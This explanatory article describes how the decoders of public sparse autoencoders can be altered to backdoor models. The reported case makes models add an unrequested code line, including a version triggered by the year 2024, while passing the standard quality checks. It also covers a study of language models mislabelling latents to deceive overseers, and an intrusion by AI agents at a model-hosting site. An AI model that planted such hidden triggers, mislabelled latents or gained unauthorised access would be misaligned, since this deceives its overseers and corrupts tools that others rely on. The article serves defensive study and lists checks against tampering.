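Researchers sometimes insert an SAE into a running model, so later layers receive the rebuilt vector ĥ instead of the original h. The SAE then affects everything the model writes. Ahlers and colleagues altered the decoders of public SAEs for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the encoders or the models. With an altered SAE inserted, the models added a harmless line that prints "Hello World" to their answers to programming tasks, although no prompt asked for it. They never did this without an SAE or with the original SAEs.

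The labels stay the same because they depend on the encoder. For any given text, the altered SAE computes

ĥ′ = b′_dec + z₁d′₁ + z₂d′₂ + …

The directions are new, but the activations z₁, z₂ and so on are the same as in the original. The same passages therefore activate each latent just as strongly as before, so an explainer model that sees only those passages has the same evidence. Detection and fuzzing scores would not change, apart from their usual noise. Ahlers and colleagues left out automatic interpretability tests for this reason.

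Labels based on the tokens a latent promotes could change only if the alteration to a single latent were large enough to change its list of promoted tokens. Ahlers and colleagues didn't test whether it was.

They did run several standard quality tests on three layers of each model. One of these, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE is inserted, with 100% meaning that none is lost.

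| Model | Answers with the added line (median over all layers) | Change in loss recovered (three layers) | Largest increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 0.0 to +0.4 points | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | −0.2 to −0.5 points | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | −1.1 to −16.3 points | 4.2% |

The clear exception is layer 19 of Qwen, where loss recovered fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. Even that drop is visible only by comparison with the original SAE. A score of 60.5% would not look suspicious by itself, since the unaltered SAE for Qwen's layer 5 scored just 21.5%.

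Two tests of how well latents can be used to make targeted changes to the model also gave similar results before and after the alteration. The share of programming tasks solved would not have signalled a problem either. Compared with the original SAEs, the share typically fell by 1.4 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen, and rose by 12.2 for Llama.

Ahlers and colleagues also trained SAEs to add the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, not 2023. At layer 6 of Gemma this worked on 98.6% of tasks, with no added lines for 2023. Most layers did much worse, with a median success rate of 9% for Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 14% for Llama. The study tested one harmless addition on one kind of task, with a single training run per layer, so it shows that such tampering is possible but not how well it would work for other purposes.

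None of this affects someone who only reads labels or checks which latents fire on a passage, because both need only the encoder's results and the model's own computation never passes through the decoder. Steering does use the decoder. Adding one latent's direction to the activation vector includes any change made to that direction, while replacing the whole vector with ĥ′ includes the changes to every active latent's direction.

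### Has anyone tampered with public labels?

*Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models asked to write and score labels can mislabel latents without an overseer noticing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate if the models that wrote and scored it might share a reason to mislead.

No published report seems to describe deliberate tampering with labels or SAEs on Neuronpedia or a similar site. The nearest case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, in which AI agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company published it within days of the intrusion, while still assessing whether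 the agents had reached partners' or customers' data.

A wrong label on a sensitive latent isn't by itself a sign of tampering. Lermen and colleagues mention a latent in a public SAE that was labelled "Portuguese events" but mattered for the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They consider a deceptive AI system an unlikely cause. Ordinary labelling errors are common enough to explain such a case, but a reader would need to know how the label was made to rule out other causes.

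### What a user can check

Ahlers and colleagues recommend that developers sign their SAE files, publish training details, and provide cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A user can compute the hash of a downloaded SAE and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two match, the user has the developer's file, though that file may still be unsafe.

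The source of a label also matters, because several people may have handled it before someone reads it. Neuronpedia accepts SAEs from outside researchers, and Lin has invited researchers to contribute activations and labels to the site's public datasets, which other people can load into their own copies of Neuronpedia.

A user can test a latent on new text, which the LessWrong post *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* calls a crucial part of checking one's understanding of it. To check whether the published examples are real without relying on the site's servers, a user can run a private copy of Neuronpedia from the code that Lin released. Recomputing the activations would reveal altered examples, or an encoder that differs from the one behind the published label, but not an altered decoder, which would leave the activations unchanged.

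A user can check a published label by having another company's model write a new one from the recomputed examples, using EleutherAI's open-source library. Explainer models often disagree even without tampering, so if the labels differ, the user still has to read the examples.

Before relying on an inserted SAE, a user can check how it affects the model by comparing the model's answers with the SAE, without it, and with a copy from a trusted source. Ahlers and colleagues suggest also varying prompt details that should make no difference, such as dates and formatting. A user who tested the team's Gemma layer 6 SAE only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

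A user needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of catching a change that affects one prompt in a thousand. Ahlers and colleagues haven't tested any of the defences they suggest. For now, the simplest way to detect an altered decoder is to compare the file with a trusted copy, because this doesn't require finding a prompt that reveals the change.
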